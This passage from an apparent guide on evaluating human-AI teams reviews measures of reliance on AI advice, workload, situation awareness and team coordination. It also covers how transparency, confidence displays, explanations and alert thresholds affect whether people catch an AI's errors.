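Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object to how researchers interpret many of these experiments. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, they argue that researchers should call a decision biased only if the participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be late. They are told that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. They lose money if they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one.

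Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the participant should not book. If one flight in ten is late, the chance is about 31%, and the participant should ignore the AI and book. Participants who don't know how often flights are late can only guess, so a wrong guess doesn't show that they rely on the AI too much or too little.

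Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 7 of those did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged the answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

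Even so, a RAIR of 0.60 describes what people did, and a randomised comparison can show that an AI raised accuracy. But researchers can't conclude that people reasoned badly, because the participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

Critics reply that real decisions rarely come with exact probabilities and a scoring rule, and that explaining such a rule may confuse people. Hullman responded in a blog post, *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023), that people at work have their own goals, but participants in an experiment leave those goals behind and may each invent a different one. A vague task therefore makes the results harder to interpret without making them more realistic.

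A decision researcher who commented on the post objected that asking people to rank CVs for a job, for example, can teach researchers something about hiring even though nobody knows the correct ranking. Hullman replied that watching recruiters fill a real job would be useful descriptive research, but that ranking CVs in a laboratory with no stated goal would be uninterpretable. That last claim seems too strong, since such an experiment could still show that people rank the same CV differently after seeing an AI's opinion, although it could not show that the new ranking is worse.

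It is harder to establish whether the AI was right in medicine. A reader of *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), another of Hullman's posts, studies patients whose condition is getting worse. Doctors can respond in many ways, from giving fluids to calling an emergency team, and successful treatment prevents the outcome that the AI predicted. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), Hullman accepts that decision theory doesn't apply where nobody can define a right answer, but argues that researchers then shouldn't grade the decisions at all. If people disagree only about how much each error matters, researchers can repeat the analysis with several plausible weightings.

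The objection applies less to a trial with experienced staff, who usually know what they are trying to achieve and how common each kind of case is. A radiologist, for example, knows that most women in a screening programme are healthy. But they can't know how accurate a new system is. Before testing reliance, the evaluator should tell staff the system's accuracy on each main kind of case, how common those cases are in the test and how much each kind of error counts.

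### How much evidence there is

For their review, Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and excluded work that was not peer-reviewed or did not measure appropriate reliance objectively, which left 22 experiments. Ten experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Their results are hard to compare because they used different measures, and no study has established what level of RAIR or RSR a safe team needs.

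A bigger limitation is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowdworkers, on tasks such as identifying birds or judging hotel reviews. Seven used a simulated AI. Novices may lack the knowledge to spot an AI's mistakes and have little to lose by accepting them, so their RSR may be a poor guide to a radiologist's. Most of the experiments also treated reliance as fixed, although people's behaviour may change as they get used to a system. The existing evidence is more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting results in a hospital.

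### Scoring real use and open-ended work

Records of people's actual work can provide better evidence. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes calculating reliance from logs that show when people accept, override or change an AI's advice. The measures include how often people accept wrong advice, how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, and when they override the AI. The reliance slope measures how strongly acceptance depends on whether the AI is right. Lee also counts avoidable errors, which are cases the team got wrong although the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right. The 200-case example has 16 + 9 = 25 of these.

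Logs can cover the same people for months and show whether their reliance changes after an update. But most of these measures require knowing the right answer, and some also require the person's answer before the advice appeared, which many products don't record. The right answer may be missing for some cases, such as cancers that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked. A log that covers only confirmed cases will then make the team look better than it is. Lee's paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that good scores on these measures lead to safer decisions.

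With chatbots, people can also check an answer before they use it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with a chatbot, measures accuracy and agreement separately for right and wrong chatbot answers. It also measures fact-checking, such as how many web pages people visit before they answer, because final answers alone don't distinguish someone who used the chatbot well by checking a correct answer from someone who accepted it blindly.

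Some questions have no single right answer, so an evaluator can't calculate RAIR or RSR for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers on personal and moral questions, when an adviser may share their conclusion, their reasons, both or neither. It cites earlier research that found people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An evaluator could therefore test whether people notice a bad argument for a view they already hold, without deciding which view is correct.

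Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI, whose output users can edit, combine or partly accept. Much of this output still contains parts that an evaluator can check. Suppose an AI agent's summary of a patient's history contains 30 factual statements, 3 of them wrong. If a doctor corrects 2 of the errors and wrongly changes 1 of the 27 true statements, the doctor has accepted a third of the wrong statements and rejected about 4% of the right ones. Where the agent's suggestions about what to do next have no single right answer, the evaluator can use expert ratings instead.

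## Measuring mental workload, situation awareness and coordination

Reliance scores record which advice people followed, but not how hard they had to work or whether they could have carried on without the AI. A radiologist might make good use of an AI's marks on scans all morning but be too tired to do so by the afternoon. A plant operator might correctly leave everything to the machine and not know what to do when it stops. Measures of workload, situation awareness and coordination can reveal such problems before accuracy falls.

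### Too much work and too little

People miss information and make errors when a task demands more than they can give, and their attention drifts when they have too little to do. Many researchers therefore assume that performance is best at a moderate workload. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) accept that both extremes can do harm, but note that people can keep up their performance for a while by trying harder, so good results may hide growing strain. They add that doing badly can make a task feel harder, so a high workload rating may be a result of errors rather than their cause.

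When people have little to do, their minds may wander. In a flight simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots were more prone to this at higher levels of automation, when they had nothing to do with the system and had already made their last radio call, although they could have used the free time to plan ahead. The experiment is described in SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide to human factors measures from an EU-funded aviation project.

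AI can also replace one kind of effort with another. If an AI drafts a discharge letter, the doctor has to check each statement against the patient's notes instead of writing the letter. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 319 people who used generative AI at work reported that their critical thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

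The evaluation group METR measured working time directly in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. When the developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the output. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason to measure effort in more than one way.

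### NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most common workload questionnaire. People rate a task on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based the questionnaire on 16 experiments, including flight simulations. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

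In the original version, they also see every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. Suppose a nurse rates an hour of checking an AI's alerts as follows:

| Scale | What the nurse rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
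| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, moving | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the nurse had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress, irritation, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. The unweighted score, often called Raw TLX, is 310 / 6 = 51.7. More than half of the difference comes from physical demand, which has no weight in the first score but counts for a sixth of the second. If the nurse's frustration rose from 50 to 80, the weighted score would rise by 2 points and the unweighted score by 5.

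*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) warns that leaving out the weights, the most common change to the procedure, makes publications hard to compare. The weights may not be worth the extra time, though. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions. The unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues recommend the unweighted version, partly because the weighting method limits even the most important scale to a third of the total.

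The unweighted NASA-TLX is enough for most workplace trials if the evaluator uses it throughout and reports all six ratings. The individual ratings matter because an average can hide a shift from doing the task to checking the AI's output. For example, if an AI lowers time pressure from 80 to 50 but raises mental demand from 50 to 80, and the other ratings don't change, the unweighted score stays the same.

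The performance scale needs special care because its low end means "good", an order that has confused people, according to NASA's manual. Staff should practise with the scales first and rate each task as soon as they finish it. If that would interrupt their work, they can watch a recording of the task and rate it later. NASA found that ratings made from recordings correlated highly with ratings made during the task.

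A single rating also can't show how workload varied within a shift. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment can, because people rate their workload from 1 to 5 every two to five minutes. Someone whose ratings are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 has an average of 2.3, which suggests a comfortable workload even though a third of the ratings were the highest possible.

### Can people rate their own workload?

Critics doubt that workload ratings measure any single thing. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. They also tested whether NASA-TLX scores rise when a task gets harder. They had 98 people type with one key by pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People who did the hard version needed about twice as many steps per character (11.8 against 5.6), but the difference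 in average workload scores (48 for the hard version, 52 for the easy one) was not statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The steps in the hard version were half as long, but people took about 5.9 seconds per character, compared with 5.6 in the easy version, so they may have waited for the letters to go round again instead of typing faster. Each person also tried only one version of the typing task, so nobody could compare the two. The same experiment does give the questionnaire some support, because a hard memory task just before the typing barely changed the ratings of the typing itself (50.6, compared with 49.9 after an easy one).

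Different measures of workload often disagree. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes a study in which workload ratings and readings from five kinds of body sensor were largely independent of one another. It also lists ten results from demanding tasks such as simulated driving. Higher overall workload went with worse performance in only four of them, while people's ratings of their own performance matched their actual results in seven.

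NASA Task Load Index scores are also hard to interpret. The steps on the scale may not be equal, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) challenges the score on such grounds. There is no agreed limit above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 1,173 scores that ranged from about 6 to 89. Two groups who only waited still averaged 12 and 15.

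Defenders answer that a measure can be useful even if it doesn't match one thing in the mind. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, De Winter (2014) argues that, from this practical point of view, workload is a construct for making predictions. Matthews and colleagues agree that ratings have helped detect dangerous demands, compare displays and predict whether an operator can take on more work. Hart also sees the disagreement between ratings and performance as a reason to collect ratings. Someone may do a hard task well but under unacceptable strain, and a dull monitoring task that looks easy can produce very high ratings.

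The defence works for comparisons but not for absolute judgements. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that a new system is more tiring if the same people rate the same work higher with it than without it. A score of 55 from a single group means very little without a comparison. *Synthetic TLX* proposes forecasting scores with simulated users before anyone does the task. These forecasts might help a designer choose which versions to test, but real staff still have to do the work and rate it.

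### Secondary tasks and signs from the body

A secondary task measures how much capacity a person has left over from the main task. For example, a radiologist reading scans might press a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If the radiologist takes an average of 400 milliseconds to respond without AI and 550 with it, the AI has probably made the main task more demanding, even if accuracy is the same. Matthews and colleagues note that response times have a true zero and equal steps, which ratings lack.

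The tone can disrupt the work, so the evaluator has to check that performance on the main task hasn't fallen. According to multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same mental resources, so a flashing light would disturb someone reading images more than a tone would. In some jobs, the evaluator can avoid an artificial task by timing replies to routine messages.

Physiological measures don't require people to respond to anything. Pupils widen within 100 to 200 milliseconds of the start of mental effort and return to normal soon after it ends, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. They can also shrink when people are bored. But light, emotion, tiredness and caffeine also affect pupil size, so a radiologist's pupils could change simply because the next image is darker.

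Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls as mental effort increases, although Matthews and colleagues report that it rose with task demands in some studies. It also responds to many other mental states, and some ways of analysing it need at least five minutes of clean recording, as *Combined Effects of Moderate Hypoxia and Sleep Restriction on Mental Workload* explains. This makes it more useful for comparing long periods of work than for finding the moment when someone became overloaded.

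Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It can track small changes in workload continuously, but movement and electrical noise spoil the signal. *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry* therefore considers it unusable in industrial settings. SafeTeam assesses body sensors in general more favorably because smaller equipment and better software have allowed researchers to record pilots in real flights.

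Even in a laboratory, EEG takes a lot of work. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, fitted 13 people with 24 electrodes each, inspected the recordings for bad sections and removed traces of blinks and muscle movements. They still describe their results as preliminary.

| Measure | What it detects best | Delay | Main cost |
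|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding a whole task felt, and why | Until the task ends | A few minutes per person |
| Instantaneous Self-Assessment | Peaks and quiet periods | Two to five minutes | Repeated short interruptions |
| Secondary task | Spare capacity | Until the next signal | May disturb the main task |
| Pupil size | Brief changes in effort | Under a second | Eye tracker, steady lighting and expert analysis |
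| Heart rate variability | Strain over longer periods | Often five minutes or more | Chest or wrist sensor, and a resting baseline |
| EEG | Rapid changes in brain activity | About a second, but cleaning the data takes much longer | Specialist staff and little movement |

A workplace trial rarely needs the last three. They make more sense when the system has to respond to the operator's state, as in adaptive automation, because questionnaire answers would come too late.

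### Situation awareness

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a nurse looks after eight patients and uses an AI that predicts which of them will get worse. Perception is knowing that the patient in bed 4 is breathing faster than an hour ago. Comprehension is recognising a possible infection. Projection is expecting the patient to need a doctor within the hour.

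The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests this knowledge directly. The evaluator freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, hides the screens and asks questions about all three levels. In the example, these might be "Which patients are breathing faster than an hour ago?", "Why did the AI flag bed 4?" and "Who will need a doctor next?" The simulation then resumes. Experts in the task help choose the questions beforehand and decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

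The usual score is the percentage of correct answers to each question. Many researchers combine these percentages, which can hide the problem they are looking for. A nurse who scores 90%, 70% and 20% on the three levels has the same average as one who scores 60% on each. The first nurse knows the current readings but can't anticipate what will happen, perhaps because the AI has been making the predictions.

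SAGAT requires a simulation that the evaluator can stop, so it doesn't work on a real ward. It also depends on memory, and a nurse who can't recall a blood pressure reading may still know where to find it. The evaluator can instead ask questions while the screens are visible and time the answers, which treats knowing where to look as part of awareness.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper because people rate themselves after the task. They rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The score is

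SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a nurse working without AI rates understanding at 15, demand at 15 and supply at 18, for a score of 18. With AI, demand falls to 8 and the other ratings stay the same, so the score rises to 25 even though the nurse doesn't report understanding any more than before.

SART and SAGAT often disagree, partly because people can't report what they failed to notice. A nurse who never saw that bed 4 was getting worse may feel well informed, especially if the shift ended well. Researchers who have given both tests to the same people have often found little or no correlation between the scores. SART is better treated as a measure of how confident and comfortable people feel, and SAGAT as a measure of what they know.

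Measuring workload is not a substitute for measuring situation awareness or coordination. In the studies Hart reviewed, workload was sometimes positively correlated with situation awareness, sometimes negatively and sometimes not at all. Working hard may make a person more aware of the situation, unless they have so much to do that they lose track of it.

### Out of the loop

A person is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing and can't readily take over. According to SafeTeam, that person notices a failure late, takes longer to understand it, and then struggles to find the right response. A higher degree of automation can make this worse, although the evidence from professionals in complex workplaces is mixed.

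These difficulties may not appear while the system works, so the evaluator has to make it fail in a simulation and time the user's response. Suppose the AI on the ward stops updating its predictions without warning. The nurse notices after 4 minutes, works out which patients it affects after 7 and has reassessed them all after 15. Nurses who had been making their own predictions and lose the same data finish in 9 minutes, so having been out of the loop added 6 minutes.

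Recording each step separately shows where the delay arises. A long wait before the nurse notices would suggest poor monitoring, while a long gap between noticing and understanding would suggest that the nurse doesn't know how the AI works. The evaluator should also score the quality of the response, because a fast reaction can be wrong, as when a driver takes the wheel within two seconds but steers into another car.

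Only the first failure surprises participants. After that they will watch the system more closely, so later trials will probably make them look better prepared than they would be after months of smooth operation. An evaluator who wants a realistic takeover time therefore gets only one good measurement from each person and needs more participants.

### Coordination

Each member of a team can be well informed and still fail to tell the others what they need to know. One way to measure this is to divide the number of pieces of information members volunteer by the number they request. If a crew volunteers 30 and requests 10, the ratio is 3. If it volunteers 12 and requests 24 after an AI joins, the ratio falls to 0.5, which means members now have to ask for much more of what they need. The count should include only useful messages, since an AI could raise the ratio by sending everyone everything.

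In a 2018 experiment by McNeese and others, 30 teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. Each team had a pilot, a navigator and a photographer and flew five 40-minute missions. The pilot was a synthetic agent in ten teams, an ordinary participant in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the last ten. The experimenter followed a script for sharing information at the right time.

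Teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as those with an ordinary participant, but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did best on the other measures. The National Academies committee reports that the synthetic agent communicated less proactively than human teammates, and that the people working with it also became less proactive over time. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have missed this change. The experiment had only ten teams per condition, and its agent was far less fluent than today's language models, so a modern agent might do better. The experiment still supports measuring how an AI affects communication between the people on a team, as well as how well the AI itself communicates.

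Shared understanding requires a different test, such as asking each team member the same questions about what the goal is, who will do the next step and what would make the team change its plan. The evaluator can take an AI agent's answers from its current plan and activity log, which are more reliable than its description of itself. If a clerk and an agent agree on 8 of 10 questions but only 5 of their shared answers are correct, their shared understanding of the work is partly wrong.

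Questionnaires can supplement these tests. SafeTeam lists an eight-item scale on how well an artificial agent supports communication, coordination, cooperation and shared thinking. The scale is easy to administer, but it records what people think of the agent's teamwork and can't show whether they became less forthcoming with one another.

An evaluator can test the team as a whole by planting a failure, such as cutting a communication link or giving the AI an outdated map, and measuring how long the team takes to return to its earlier rate of correct work. For example, a team that normally handles 20 cases an hour might drop to 8 and take 30 minutes to get back to 20. The evaluator can also check messages from that period to see whether someone noticed the problem but didn't pass it on. The committee considers such measures of resilience promising but still at an early stage, so an organisation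 should compare its own teams with one another rather than look for a universal standard.

### Choosing measures and reading them together

SafeTeam advises against using every measure at once. The following combinations are reasonable starting points.

| Setting | Workload | Situation awareness | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work with a chatbot | Unweighted NASA-TLX, time spent checking | Questions about the finished work, without the AI | Usually unnecessary for one person |
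| Hospital ward or reading room | Short ratings at breaks, NASA-TLX after a shift | Brief questions at a quiet moment | Observed handovers and missed messages |
| Cockpit or control room simulator | NASA-TLX, secondary task, perhaps eye tracking | SAGAT, takeover time | Volunteered information, recovery after a planted failure |
| Supervising several software agents | Ratings every few minutes, time to answer an agent's request | Questions about what each agent is doing and will do next | Agreement between the person's account and the agents' logs |
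| Driving or flying outside a simulator | Ratings after the trip, heart rate | Questions afterwards, only if they don't distract from the task | Recorded communication |

No single result is enough to diagnose a problem. For example, low workload is a good sign if situation awareness is also good, but a warning sign if awareness is poor.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
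| Low workload, poor awareness | The person is out of the loop | Takeover time after a planted failure |
| High workload, good performance | The person is compensating with extra effort | Results late in the shift, and spare capacity |
| Low workload ratings, slow responses to a secondary task | The person underestimates the effort or has stopped paying attention | Errors on the main task, and where the person looks |
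| High SART score, poor SAGAT score | The person feels informed but has missed important facts | Which of the three levels is weakest |
| Less time pressure, more mental demand | Effort has moved from doing to checking | Whether the checks catch the AI's errors |
| Good individual awareness, slow team recovery | People know what is wrong but don't share it | Who knew about the failure first, and whom they told |

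## Designing what the operator sees and controls

When people miss an AI's errors or struggle to take over from it, the interface may be the cause. It should mainly help people tell good advice from bad, so designers should check separately how each change affects people's responses to right advice and to wrong advice.

### Goals, reasons and expected outcomes

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of what an AI agent should show its operator. The model's three levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The examples here come from the hospital agent that arranges follow-up appointments.

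| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, current state and proposed action | Book the patient into the heart clinic on 14 May |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The discharge note asks for a review within six weeks, and the nearer clinic is full |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | The patient will be seen in week five, but this clinic cancels one appointment in ten |

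A display doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because people who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

Transparency seems to help on average, but it may help less when the automation fails, which is when people need it most. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which more transparency reduced errors substantially (an effect size of −0.99). The reduction was much smaller when the automation failed (−0.44) than in routine work (−1.02), and people's dependence on the automation rose more during failures (0.92 against 0.22).

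In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each mission, with help from software that recommended the right one 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed the software's calculations and the expected effect of conditions such as rain.

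Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, and people decided faster and reported less workload. The fuller display made the software's errors visible. For example, if the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph. But people apparently used the graph more to confirm good advice than to look for mistakes.

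Other experiments have had mixed results. According to the review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Mercado and others found that people were best at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they saw all three levels of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

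One unclear detail can undo the benefit of explaining a recommendation. The 2018 review describes an experiment with RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes for a convoy. Giving a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", made people less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", returned performance to roughly its level when no reason was given. The reviewers suspect that people found the time hard to interpret. A designer should test whether users can say what each item on the screen means and what they would do differently because of it.

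### When showing confidence helps

A confidence display helps only if it is accurate, gives people information they don't already have, and they have a better option than following the AI when its confidence is low. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of one half of cases and 60% of the other, while a nurse is right in 75% of each half. If the display shows which half a case belongs to, the nurse can follow the AI in the first half and use their own judgement in the second. Accuracy then rises to 82.5%, from the 75% that either would achieve alone.

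The gain disappears if the display shows 90% for every case, or if the nurse could already tell which cases the AI finds hard. As with handing over cases by confidence, it also disappears if the nurse gets only 60% of the AI's hard cases right.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested an accurate confidence display by showing about half of their participants whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Its advice was correct 90% of the time when it was highly confident and 60% of the time when it was somewhat confident. People rejected wrong advice more often when confidence was lower (74% against 64%), but they also accepted correct advice less often (87% against 91%). Overall, they did no better than people who saw no confidence rating.

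People with the display were already right on about 88% of the high-confidence missions, so accepting all the high-confidence advice would have gained them only two points. A low rating also didn't show them what was wrong. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, pilots often rejected all low-confidence advice about icing, including the advice that was right.

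A language model's answer can contain many claims, so designers also have to decide whether to show uncertainty for the whole answer or for parts of it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

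| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting words raised agreement by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, yet they checked fewer outside sources, perhaps because the diagram of the reasoning felt like a check in itself.

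The displays differed in layout and in the source of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The word scores came from the probabilities the model gave each word, while the other scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The researchers did not select answers for which the scores were accurate. The results are a reason for caution about current displays, but better estimates might still help. Until designers have such estimates, linking each doubtful claim to a source is safer than colouring its words.

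### Telling users about known limits

Designers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. During the introduction, four groups saw either no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

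The warning had small and inconsistent effects. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with seeing no examples, but not their overall trust once the researchers allowed for differences between people. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But the AI's accuracy differed between the sets, so the match would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%.

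Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to improve with experience. The study measured participants' opinions of the predictions, not whether they followed them. A general warning is still worth giving, but the interface should repeat it when it applies, for example by marking a photo as too blurred for a reliable result.

### Explanations that help people check

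Explanations are meant to let people combine their own knowledge with the AI's. If an agent shows that it planned a route around a bridge closure, an operator who knows the bridge has reopened can correct the plan. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and the pooled experiments give conflicting results on whether explanations improve team performance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations did more to persuade people to follow an AI's advice than to help them check it. Participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, they followed 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9% without, but they overrode about as much of the wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). Their accuracy improved because most of the advice was right.

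Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photos and one based on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more, although the AI was no more likely to be right. When the assessments disagreed, the display made no difference. The researchers suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

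An explanation is more useful if people can check it against something the AI didn't write, in less time than it would take to do the task themselves. Suppose an AI writes in a summary that a patient stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, in March. The explanation "doctors often stop warfarin because of the risk of bleeding" would sound just as reasonable if the AI had made up the event. A link to the doctor's note from March lets the reader check the claim in a few seconds.

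Some evidence supports this distinction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it led to the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not follow more wrong advice than people who saw none, whereas earlier studies had found that general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The researchers caution that checking may be harder with longer or more complex documents. In another experiment, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself.

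*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring explanations by how well readers who see them judge whether the AI's answer is right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and equal weight to answers that readers would judge correctly and incorrectly without the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

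Zhu and colleagues, who mostly used language models as the readers, found that more accurate AI systems did not give explanations that were easier to check. For one small model, training on people's preferences lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.60 on wrong maths answers that were already hard to spot, perhaps because the explanations became more fluent. Changing the style or matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help, but adding new information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a maths problem or the result of an outside fact-check.

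In one study, 19 students correctly judged 83.6% of maths answers without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI readers agreed only moderately with the students, so a designer should repeat such tests with the product's intended users.

### When to alert

As in the breast-screening example, even a good detector gives mostly false alerts when the problem is rare, but the threshold affects how many. Suppose 1% of cases are true, meaning the problem is present. The system has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of true cases, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of the others. The share of alerts that are true is

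(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

Among 10,000 cases, the system gives 590 alerts and catches 95 of the 100 true cases. Suppose a stricter threshold raises specificity to 99% and lowers sensitivity to 80%. The system then gives 179 alerts, of which 80 (45%) are true, but it misses 20 true cases instead of 5.

A designer can use both thresholds to create two kinds of alert. The 179 cases above the stricter threshold get an urgent alert. The other 411, of which only 15 are true, go on a list for someone to check later. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which such graded alarms worked better than simple ones, but also experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which graded information didn't help. The list is useful only if somebody has time to read it before the problem does harm.

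False alarms and misses harm operators' behaviour in different ways. In alarm research, "compliance" means acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" has the narrower meaning of not taking precautions when it is silent. In an example from Yamani (2025), *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, people who leave a building when the smoke detector sounds are complying, and people who stay because it is silent are relying on it. Dixon and Wickens linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*.

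*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision warning system. Some versions of the system were prone to false alarms and others to misses. Earlier experiments had left open whether people reacted differently to the two kinds of error because one was easier to notice, so the researchers made both equally noticeable. People complied less with the system prone to false alarms and relied less on the system prone to misses, but both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount.

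A trust questionnaire can't show which kind of error is causing a problem. If staff ignore real alerts, the designer should look for false alarms. If they keep checking everything themselves while the system is silent, it has probably missed something before, and it is no longer saving them much work. Yamani's slides on the experiment list the unreliable systems as 70% reliable and describe an error rate of about 30% as unrealistically high. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than their size for designing a real product.

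The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers set mine-detection systems to flag almost anything suspicious because missing a mine is dangerous. That can be the right choice, but operators then need time to check many false alarms and should know how many to expect.

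### Enough time to take over

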